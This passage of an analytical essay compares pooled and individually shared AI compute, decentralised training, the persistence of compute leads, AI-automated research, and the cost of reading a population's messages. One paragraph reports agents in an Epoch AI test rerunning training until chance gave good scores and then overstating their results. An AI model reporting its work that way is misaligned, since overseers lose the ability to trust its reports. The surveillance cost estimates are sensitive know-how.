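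Inside a data centre, by contrast, joining more chips together wastes very little computing power. *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes a training test in which Nvidia tripled a cluster from 4,096 to 12,288 chips and got 2.95 times the total speed. The much larger Colossus 2 data centre joins 550,000 chips, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*.

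The size of a single training run is limited because using more chips means moving more data between them. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the limit at about 2 × 10^28 operations for a three-month run with present technology. At peak speed, the government's 195,000 chips would perform about 3 × 10^27 operations in that time, well below the limit.

Training a model is the largest of the tasks that can't be divided, since half a training run doesn't produce half a useful model. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion parameters in August 2026. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run needs 792 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for about three months and will take 2.7 × 10^24 operations. Roughly 900,000 people would have to pool their equal shares to supply that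 much compute in the same period. The government could do more than a hundred such runs at once.

### Equal claims on shared machines

Nobody can use a five-hundredth of a chip by itself, so equal shares have to mean equal claims on shared data centres. Each person is entitled to the same amount of computing a day, and an operator runs everyone's requests together on the same machines. The country with equal shares could have the same data centres as the country with the pool.

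The two countries then differ only in their rules about who may use the machines and for what. An operator who could ignore those rules would control the whole pool, regardless of people's formal claims to it. Smaller sites would make taking control harder. Inference doesn't need one huge data centre, so a country of 100 million people could divide its 195,000 chips among many towns. Groups of seven chips would give it about 28,000 separate machines, each big enough for the 500-gigabyte model. The country would lose some efficiency, and no group could train a large model, but nobody could redirect all the country's compute from one control room.

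### Discoveries and personal service

A larger country with the same hardware per person as a smaller one still has an advantage, because some uses of compute have to be repeated for each person, while others produce a result that everyone can share. Tutoring a million children takes about a million times as much compute as tutoring one, but a better battery design needs to be found only once, and then every factory can use it.

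The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is an example of a discovery that only has to be made once. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 after working on it with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that software can check. Independent mathematicians had verified the proof by the next day. Anyone can now rely on the result without repeating the search.

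Suppose the countries of 1.4 billion and 10 million people from the earlier example both use half their compute for personal service and half for research. Their citizens get equally good service, but the larger country has about 1.35 million chips working on research and the smaller has 9,750. If the smaller country has a 1% chance of making some discovery in a year through repeated attempts, the larger one has a 76% chance. Or the larger country could match all of the smaller one's research with less than half a percent of its compute and use the rest to give its citizens almost twice as much personal service.

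Total compute therefore matters most for making discoveries, while compute per person matters most for providing services. But the larger country keeps its lead only in what it doesn't share. Once it publishes a discovery, people in the smaller country can use it without having spent any compute on it.

In the opening case, both countries have the same total compute, so size gives neither an advantage in research, but they may divide that compute very differently between research and everyday use. A person who uses their share for their own needs gets the whole benefit, while someone who uses it for research that helps everyone gets a hundred-millionth of the benefit. Most people would probably use their share for themselves. If they gave 1% of their compute to research and the government gave half, as OpenAI did in 2025, the government would have 50 times as much research compute from the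 same number of chips. This may be the most important effect of pooling, and it requires no secrecy or special technical skill.

### Where a population does better

A director who controls all the compute can spend all of it on an unsound approach. Suppose a problem has ten approaches, each with an independent 50% chance of being sound, and each unit of compute spent on a sound approach has a 1% chance of success. A director who puts all 1,000 units on a favourite approach succeeds half the time, because an unsound approach fails however much compute it gets. If the units are instead shared among people who happen to spread evenly across the ten approaches, with 100 units on each, at least one of them succeeds 98% of the time.

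A sensible director would spread the units in the same way. But the director has to decide which approaches are plausible, and an idea that looks foolish to that one person gets no units. The HAWK attack depended on an idea that one of the agents had dismissed. Progress on the Riemann hypothesis also came from more than one direction. Understanding AI reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a rival proof without AI and had shared drafts with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still working through the 900-page draft.

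A director also knows very little about what people need. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this argument about central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which machine in a factory is idle, and it is scattered among people who could never pass all of it on to a planner. Prices let them coordinate anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it without needing to know why. Similarly, a farmer knows which question about a sick animal is worth a day's tokens, whereas an official who allocates compute for 100 million people has to guess.

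AI weakens Hayek's argument somewhat, since a government with a large inference budget could read and summarise far more reports than any planning office of the 1940s. It would still need people to write those reports truthfully, and they may have reasons not to. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that people and companies hold vast amounts of private data, including conversations and recordings from cars, that they don't want to give AI developers. Because they are willing to use this data on machines they control, a population with equal shares could have some data that a pool lacks, unless the government takes it.

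A government that owns all the chips it uses may still have to work like a group of separate owners if its restricted data has to stay at different sites. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes how three American nuclear weapons laboratories set up joint training of AI models, using a system in which restricted data never leaves the laboratory it came from. The laboratories tested the system by training existing models of up to 70 billion parameters on scientific papers divided evenly among the three sites.

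Large organisations also waste resources, and RAND's description of China's chip allocation as inefficient suggests that governments do too. How much this matters depends on the work. A pool that wastes half its units completes only half as many separate tasks as 1,000 people would. On the single hard task, its remaining 500 units still give it a 39% chance of success, compared with 0.1% for a person working alone. A badly run government would be a poor provider of everyday AI services, but could still be far better at breaking codes than its unorganised citizens.

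### Pooling by rent and by gift

People can combine their compute without a government, most easily by renting it. Renting one H100-equivalent costs an estimated $2.64 an hour in 2026, based on OpenAI's spending, so seven cost about $18 an hour. A few neighbours could afford that for an evening, but most customers pay a company by the token, and the company finds enough other users to use the machine's full capacity.

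At the same price, one person's equal share for a day is worth about 12 cents. If 100 million people each gave up one day's share, they could give a project as much compute as the government's entire pool for that day, worth about $12 million. Each person would lose very little but would also have little reason to take part. Asking someone, explaining the project and keeping track of their promise would probably cost more than 12 cents.

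A large amount of compute is much easier to get from one donor than from many people. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says that the compute for Marin's run was a gift from the foundation of Lori Huang and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The project publishes its code, data and results as it goes, so anyone can learn from the run. But a project that needs a gift this large depends on the donor, and equal shares were supposed to avoid that kind of dependence.

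### Decentralised training

Volunteers can also train a model together over the internet on chips they already own. Kryś and colleagues call this "decentralised training" when a community supplies the compute and no central body coordinates the work. When one company trains a model across several of its own sites, they call it "distributed training". The two use similar techniques, but only decentralised training lets people with small shares make a large model without handing control to someone else.

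The main difficulty is slow connections. In the simplest method, each participant has a full copy of the model and trains it on different text. After every step, they all exchange the changes to their parameters and average them. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that with a model of 671 billion parameters and home connections of 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days. Training would require 235,000 exchanges, so it would last around 5,000 years.

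Researchers have found three main ways to reduce the traffic:

- Participants can exchange changes less often. With a method called DiLoCo, each one trains alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges, with only a small loss of quality.
- They can send less each time. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096, rounded each to two bits and carried the remainder over to later rounds. This made the messages more than 146 times smaller.
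- They can divide up the model itself. Avraham and colleagues split theirs into seven stages, so a participant needed only enough memory for one stage, and compressed what passed between stages about a hundredfold.

The table compares three decentralised runs with Marin's conventional run. The operation counts for Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B are estimates that assume six operations per parameter per training token.

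| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 112 H100s at 14 nodes |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | up to 20 contributors at once, each with at least eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips |
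| Marin (conventional) | 535 billion, of which 23 billion work on each token | 18.75 trillion planned | 2.7 × 10^24 | 792 GB200s |

Covenant-72B used the most compute of the three decentralised runs. Its participants alternated 20 minutes of training with 70 seconds of exchanging model updates, which kept their chips busy about 94.5% of the time. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly higher than the 65.6% scored by Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. However, LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and the two models were trained on different data.

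Anyone could join the Covenant-72B run without permission, but eight B200 chips are the combined equal shares of about 9,000 people. Pluralis-8B, trained by Avraham and colleagues, was much closer to pooling by ordinary individuals. Its 40-day run continued even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. It processed 63% as much text per unit of compute as a run on H100s in a data centre would have.

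Strangers can also cheat, such as by copying someone else's work to collect a reward. Lidin and colleagues used a program that tested whether each contribution improved the model's predictions, and whether it helped most on the text assigned to that contributor. In Avraham and colleagues' system, no participant has the whole model, so contributors could in principle keep joint control of it and share in its value. That would give a voluntary group something like a government's ability to keep its results. But the company behind Pluralis-8B still had some central control, because it ran the service that admitted new machines.

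### How far volunteers are from the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest conventional ones. The compute used in decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for conventional runs, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (June 2026) still found promising results mainly for models of a few billion parameters, and called for standard comparisons of the costs of decentralised and conventional training.

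Growth may stop well before volunteers catch up, because catching up would take enormous amounts of hardware. Epoch AI estimated how much volunteers could gather by looking at two earlier networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins for medical research, was fast enough at its peak to perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. The machines behind Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, which would pay for a data centre capable of a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations. On that basis, decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. Kryś and colleagues caution that Folding@home's calculations differed greatly from AI training, so its speed is only a rough guide.

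Adding participants also makes each one less useful. Going from one DiLoCo participant to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a third. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a conventional run to produce an equally good model.

Meanwhile, the largest owners keep building. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the doubling time for the record capacity of a single data centre at seven months. Large companies can also use any technique that volunteers invent. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a single training run across a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart, that together draw 10 gigawatts. Better methods for training over slow connections therefore help small holders work together, but don't necessarily narrow the gap between them and the biggest companies.

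Groups can share the work of running a finished model much more easily than the work of training one, because separate attempts at a task need hardly any communication. Each group only has to send in its answer. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines over the internet to produce worked solutions for training its INTELLECT-2 model, and the machines doing this inference supplied four times as much compute as those doing the training. In the opening case, both countries already have the model. The 100 million people could therefore use thousands of local machines to come close to the government's results on a hard task with a checkable answer, if enough people joined in and didn't mind everyone knowing what they were looking for.

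## Whether a compute lead lasts or fades

The same number of chips can run better AI every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computation. Owners with few chips can soon do what those with many could do before, but by then the larger owners can do more too. Whether the gap closes depends mainly on the kind of work. It tends to close on work with a natural limit, such as answering a fixed set of questions, but it can last indefinitely on work that can always get longer or harder.

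### Two effects of falling costs

Training a program to classify 93% of a standard set of photographs correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of such falls in cost. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model.

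Together, these effects mean that the biggest spenders reach a new ability first, companies with moderate budgets reach it later, and individuals reach it last. By then the biggest spenders have usually moved on to something better.

How much a compute lead matters depends on the task. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now helps little with that task. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling, and it lets everyone else catch up. Other abilities appear quite suddenly once a model passes some threshold, as three-digit addition did in language models, and for a while only the biggest spenders have them.

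The access effect could be very large in the opening case. If costs keep falling five- to tenfold a year, as Epoch AI roughly estimates, then in eight to eleven years one person's share, a hundred-millionth of the pool, could do the work the whole pool does now. But the pool would have improved just as much by then.

The largest developers have increased their spending faster than others, which widens the gap between them, while open-weight models let people use AI without paying to train it. Pilz and colleagues leave out both effects for simplicity, assuming that everyone's spending stays constant and that people can use only the models they train themselves.

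### The argument that small budgets catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small developers will catch up even if the leader's spending grows exponentially. They measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If C is the training compute, the loss of a well-designed model is roughly:

L(C) = A × C^(−α) + L₀

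Gundlach and colleagues use A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7, where L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. With these values, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining removable loss, so each gain is smaller than the last.

They then compare two developers who both start by spending $1,000 on a training run. The "meek" developer spends $1,000 every year, while the leader's spending grows 3.57-fold a year. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year for both of them and algorithms improve 2.8-fold, so the meek developer's effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year and the leader's grows 14-fold. If both start with compute C₀, the gap in loss after t years is:

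A × (3.92^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−α)

Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap between them must eventually shrink too. The table gives the formula's values for a starting budget of 10^20 operations, which is assumed to cost $1,000.

| Years | Leader's spending compared with the meek developer's | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 (the peak) |
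| 10 | 336,000 times | 0.09 |
| 20 | 113 billion times | 0.01 |

The timing is uncertain. With an older estimate of α, 0.057, the gap takes about ten years to peak. The last row is impossible in practice because the leader would be spending $113 trillion on one training run, about as much as the world produces in a year. The leader's spending would have to stop growing long before that, which would help the meek developer.

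People who only run models should catch up sooner than people who train them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a user who pays a fixed price per token can afford a model about nine times as large each year. This is a very strong effect, because a model ten times as large corresponds to about a hundred times the training compute. They compared the best models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens with the best at any price, and found that the cheaper models had quickly closed much of the gap on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. Their evidence on small training budgets was inconclusive. When they used model size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap between small-budget models and the best models was constant or even growing.

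The weakest part of the argument is its use of loss, because models with nearly the same loss can differ greatly in ability. Very little of the text that models learn from involves arithmetic, for instance, so a model that has mastered arithmetic may have only a slightly lower loss than one that hasn't. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this. They are also unsure whether their argument applies to models that learn from data they generate themselves, since such models are not only learning to predict a fixed body of human writing.

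### Which gaps close

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a paper from the same research group at MIT, correct the earlier argument by asking which measures of performance it applies to. Let P(C) be the performance that compute C buys on some measure, where P never falls as C rises. The smaller developer's effective compute grows by a factor of a each year and the leader's by a larger factor b. The gap closes if:

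P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t grows

Their first theorem is that the gap always closes if P has an upper limit, because both developers approach the same limit. Their second is that if P has no upper limit and grows fairly regularly, the gap closes if and only if P(C) / log log C tends to zero, meaning that performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

Log log C grows very slowly, rising by the same small amount each time compute is squared, for example from 10^25 operations to 10^50. A measure with no upper limit therefore has to be almost flat for the gap to close.

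| How performance grows with compute | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|
| It approaches an upper limit | Closes |
| More slowly than log log C | Closes |
| As log log C | Settles at a constant size |
| As log C | Grows by the same amount each year |
| As a power of C | Grows exponentially |

Fogelson and colleagues prove that if both developers' compute grows more slowly, as a power of time instead of exponentially, the same gaps still close but take longer.

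### Success rate and task length

The same progress can look like convergence on one measure and divergence on another. Suppose a task consists of n steps, and a model gets each step wrong with probability ε. The longest task it can complete with probability q has about this many steps:

n ≈ −log(q) / ε

A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. A second model that makes a mistake on only 0.1% of steps has an even chance of completing a 693-step task. The second model can do jobs ten times as long, even though its lead on a test of single steps, 99.9% against 99%, hardly seems worth paying for.

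Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's time horizons for a 50% success rate. They assume the leader's horizon doubles every seven months, as METR had found. A developer whose spending has stayed constant since GPT-4 came out in March 2023 moves along the same path at 55% of the leader's speed. The table applies their constants to three dates.

| Start of year | Leader's task length | Smaller developer's task length | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Smaller developer's success |
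|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.7 hours | 37 minutes | 70% | 40% |
| 2030 | 318 hours | 8.3 hours | 99% | 86% |
| 2035 | 121,000 hours | 217 hours | over 99.9% | 99% |

On one-hour tasks, the leader's advantage falls from 31 percentage points to one, but over the same period its advantage in task length grows from about 4.5-fold to more than 550-fold. By 2035 the leader could do a project that would take one person about sixty working years, while the smaller developer could do one that would take a person about five weeks.

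Fogelson and colleagues stress that these numbers are illustrations. In their model, the leader's spending triples every year, so a leader that spent $10 million on a training run in 2023 would spend over $4 trillion on one by 2035. If its spending stopped growing earlier, the gap in task length would be much smaller.

The right measure depends on what the user needs. The strongest chess programs keep getting stronger, but a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from a larger computer. The same is roughly true of someone who wants a reliable answer to an ordinary medical question. But a government that wants the longest possible research project done does benefit from a larger computer.

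In the opening case, everyone's compute grows at the same rate, so the pool stays 100 million times as large as one share. The gap in success rates still closes, but on measures without a limit, a constant ratio of compute can preserve a constant ratio of performance. At the rate implied by AISI's hacking tests, an actor with ten times a rival's budget can do tasks about 4.5 times as long. If that relationship held as both budgets grew, the actor would keep that advantage for as long as it had ten times the budget.

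### Inference budgets over time

The theorems also apply to inference. Suppose two actors have equally good models, but one can increase its tokens per task faster. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so Fogelson and colleagues conclude that the actor with fewer tokens eventually catches up on any fixed set of tasks. If reliability is instead measured by how many times rarer failures have become, the gap can keep growing.

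They also cite two cases in which the gains from extra inference seem to run out even though the measure has no theoretical limit. Playing strength levelled off in Jones's board games, and Ord found sharply falling returns in METR's task lengths. AISI's later results make the second case less convincing, at least for hacking, where progress was still rising steadily at 100 million tokens.

Fogelson and colleagues don't know what happens when one actor's training and inference budgets both grow, because nobody has a good formula for the two together. They also don't estimate the economic gain from using a growing inference budget to do more tasks, with the same amount of inference on each. That gain matters a great deal for governments, because a government can use a model to read twice as many documents even if the model's test scores don't improve. Pilz and colleagues similarly note that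 large compute owners can still run more copies of a model, or faster ones, after its performance has reached a ceiling.

The theorems also leave out contests that reward only the best performer, in which even a tiny lead can be enough.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models give the best available measure of how long a lead in models lasts, because everyone gets access to the same ability when they are released. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates. According to the newest, from 16 October 2026, the best open-weight model at hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performs as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. The Lyptus Research estimate in the table comes from a report by The Decoder.

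| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Judging furniture assembly from photos | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates in the table use different tests, so they don't show that open-weight models are falling further behind. AISI has used its own hacking tests throughout. It found a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, and by its measure the gap has since narrowed.

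A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. According to Epoch AI, the four-month lag in general ability corresponded to about the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. If progress speeds up, the same four months will cover a larger improvement. These lags start at the release of closed models, so they leave out any better models that developers have not released.

### What a lead of half a year permits

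Lyptus Research estimates that the length of the hacking tasks the best models can do has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, a model six to seven months behind can do tasks a little less than half as long as the leader's.

A larger inference budget could make up for a weaker model. When Lyptus Research gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the length of task it could do rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That equals about ten months of progress at the estimated rate. A government with an open-weight model and five times the tokens might therefore outperform someone who has the best closed model but a small budget. It would still be behind a rival with both the best model and a large budget.

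The government in the opening case could complete over 14,000 projects the size of the HAWK attack in six months, and some of the results would outlast its lead. If it copied a rival's files, it would still have them after the rival got an equally good model. But a software flaw would stop being useful once someone else found and fixed it, and other people's models would soon be able to do that.

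Exclusive access is worth least where open-weight models can already do the task. Developers of the Firefox browser often publish a security fix in their code before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn such fixes into working attacks for six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. A closed model's half-year lead makes no difference for an attack like this.

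CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Keeping those models closed won't prevent attacks that open models already make possible, but it may delay harder ones by several months. Uren (2026) therefore went too far in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, which argued in June that the short lag between closed and open models had made it pointless to debate who should have access to Anthropic's most capable hacking model.

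### Inference that produces training data

A compute lead could grow instead of fading for several reasons. One is that a developer can use inference to improve the model itself. If the developer has a way to verify solutions, it can run the model on many problems, keep the correct solutions and train the model on them. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts, so that a million attempts give about a thousand correct solutions. If training on these raises the success rate to one in a hundred, the next million attempts give about ten thousand, probably including some to harder problems.

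AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, using search to choose its moves. Its developers trained its neural network to predict the moves that search had chosen, so the next search started from a better network. This approach can work for mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, but it is much harder to apply to political advice.

An owner with a lot of compute can turn a temporary increase in inference into a lasting advantage by training the resulting improvement into the model. It then doesn't have to repeat the extra inference for every task, as it would if it used that inference after release, the case in Ord's argument about deployment. But anyone who steals or downloads the model's parameters also gets the improvement, without needing the compute that produced it.

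Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. An open-weight developer can't easily do the same, because it doesn't see what people do with a model on their own machines.

### Revenue and secret models

A company with better models can earn more and spend the money on chips. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026.

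Chinese AI companies have much less to reinvest than OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as those two do. This could slow progress in the best open-weight models, many of which come from China, though it hasn't yet produced a long lag.

A government can pay for chips out of taxes, so it doesn't need customers, but it has to keep buying to avoid falling behind. The $5 billion that would rent half a percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026 would rent only about a fifth of a percent a year later, if prices stayed the same and the world total again grew 2.6-fold. To keep its half percent, the government would have to spend $13 billion in the second year and $34 billion in the third, or less if rents fell.

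Secrecy can also slow smaller developers. Gundlach and colleagues' argument depends on these developers getting the same algorithmic improvements as everyone else. In Fogelson and colleagues' illustration, shared algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, so the smaller developer progresses at 55% of the leader's speed. If the leader kept some improvements secret and the smaller developer got only a 1.4-fold improvement a year, it would progress at 26% of the leader's speed. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the smaller developer would still eventually catch up on measures with an upper limit, as long as some progress is shared.

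Leading developers keep some models to themselves. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript about an investigation by METR, says that in October 2026 Anthropic had three internal models better than any public one. A government that owns chips but lacks access to such models could be further behind than the figures for open-weight models suggest.

### AI that does AI research

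AI that helps build better AI could widen a lead more than anything else. The better model could then speed up research further, a process known as recursive self-improvement. If this process became fast enough, a small lead could quickly become a very large one.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had an automated research intern, a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them.

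*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a stricter test by Epoch AI of whether an agent could carry out a whole research project alone. The agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the researchers' method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

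GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods from memory. A more generous reading puts the figure at 35%, but its method made training much slower. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, then wrote reports that overstated how original and successful their methods were. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, didn't match the human method even though it was probably in their training data.

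Agents don't always use the resources they have. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The agents dropped their most ambitious goals within a day, and the papers' human authors rejected both results. More than half of the model budget was left unspent, so a budget a hundred times larger would probably not have helped.

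They do better when a single number measures success. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude worked on how a weak AI model could teach a stronger one. A score of 1 meant the stronger model reached its full ability. Two human researchers scored 0.23 in a week. The copies of Claude scored 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But when Anthropic tried the best method on one of its own commercial models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

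METR (2026) reports that agents generally outperform people when research budgets are small and do worse when they are large, because the returns to spending on agents fall faster than the returns to spending on people. For now, this limits what a government could gain by giving agents an enormous budget. METR expects this pattern to end at some point. After that, whoever has the most compute could keep using it to produce more research without hiring more researchers.

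### The speed-up at Anthropic

The newest evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which took 11 weeks and used internal test scores, training data and interviews. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's best guess is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. That implies Anthropic would have been improving its AI about 1.2 times as fast as a year earlier without that help.

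These results are compatible with Epoch AI's because Epoch AI tested whether an agent could replace researchers, while METR measured how fast a company progressed when agents and researchers worked together. People still choose the direction of the work and check the results, but agents can save them a lot of time on everything else. A feedback loop can therefore begin well before AI can do research alone.

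The 80% estimate is hard to judge from outside because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public report. METR says readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. The measured speed-up also covers mainly tasks that are easy to test, where AI research agents do best.

If the leader alone doubled its speed, a rival progressing at the old rate would fall behind each year by another year of progress at that rate. But rivals can use agents too, including open-weight ones, and the available estimates don't yet show open-weight models falling steadily further behind.

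### Whether experiments limit the feedback loop

AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If agents produce a hundred times as many ideas but a company has the same hardware for testing them, progress may speed up very little. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI names compute as a possible constraint that could become more important as others disappear. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company was getting more compute and using more agents at the same time, so it is hard to separate the two causes.

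To see why the answer matters, suppose agents multiply research labour by 100 while the compute for experiments stays the same.

| How labour and compute combine | Speed of progress |
|---|---|
| Each experiment needs a fixed amount of both | No change |
| Progress follows the square root of labour × compute | 10 times as fast |
| Labour alone determines progress | 100 times as fast |

Better researchers can probably make up for part of a compute disadvantage, but not all of it. They can learn more from a small experiment, which saves compute, but some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, so someone eventually has to run the large experiment. For example, Claude's result on teaching stronger models came from small models and disappeared on a commercial one.

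METR's findings are some evidence against a tight limit. METR concluded that extra computing power wasn't the source of Anthropic's speed-up, and Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, so outsiders can't check it. A limit could also appear later, once agents have sped up everything except the experiments.

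In an OpenAI survey of its researchers, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep their best coding agents for three months. This suggests that the agents are worth a large share of the team's experiments, but the answers are opinions about a hypothetical trade.

Agents also use chips. By October, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth were each using at least $23,000. At $2.64 an hour per H100-equivalent, $2,400 would rent about 38 of them for a full day. The median researcher's agents probably use fewer, since customer prices include a profit, but they still take up hardware that experiments could use.

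If experiments limit the feedback loop, it will be slower, but the largest owners of compute will have the biggest advantage. A small developer could use the same agents and get the same ideas, but couldn't test as many of them. If experiments matter little, progress could be much faster, and a small group with a stolen or open-weight model might be able to start its own feedback loop. In either case, a government with many chips and few AI researchers would gain once agents could do research without supervision. But Epoch AI's test suggests that in October 2026 such a government would still have needed people who could tell a real discovery from a misleading report.

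## What a government could do to its own population

A government could use a large pool of compute on its own people in two ways. It could run a cheap model an enormous number of times on easy work, such as reading everyone's messages, or use a great deal of computation on one hard problem, such as finding a flaw that lets it unlock phones. Reading text has become so cheap that a state hardly needs a large pool for it. A large pool matters more for hard problems, and for replacing the officials and soldiers whom a ruler would otherwise have to persuade.

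### The cost of reading everything

Suppose a government wants a model to read 20,000 tokens a day for each of 100 million people. That is about 15,000 words, enough to cover most people's messages, emails, searches and posts. The total is 2 trillion tokens a day, or 730 trillion a year. At $0.10 per million tokens, reading all of it costs $73 million a year, or 73 cents per person.

In November 2026, $0.10 per million tokens read was a normal price for a small, cheap model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who tracks model prices on his blog, lists it for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember. These models cost another $0.50 per million tokens they write, so a 100-token note on each person every day would add about $2 million a year.

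Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% in July, to $0.20. At the old price of about $1, the same reading would have cost around $730 million a year. Some of the fall comes from companies undercutting one another, so prices could rise again. But OpenAI's *Pricing* also lists a half-price option for customers who can wait for their results, as a government reading the previous day's messages usually can.

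The work would also use only a small share of the industry's capacity. Reading 100 million people's text takes about 60 trillion tokens a month. According to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*, Google's models were processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026. That is over fifty times as many.

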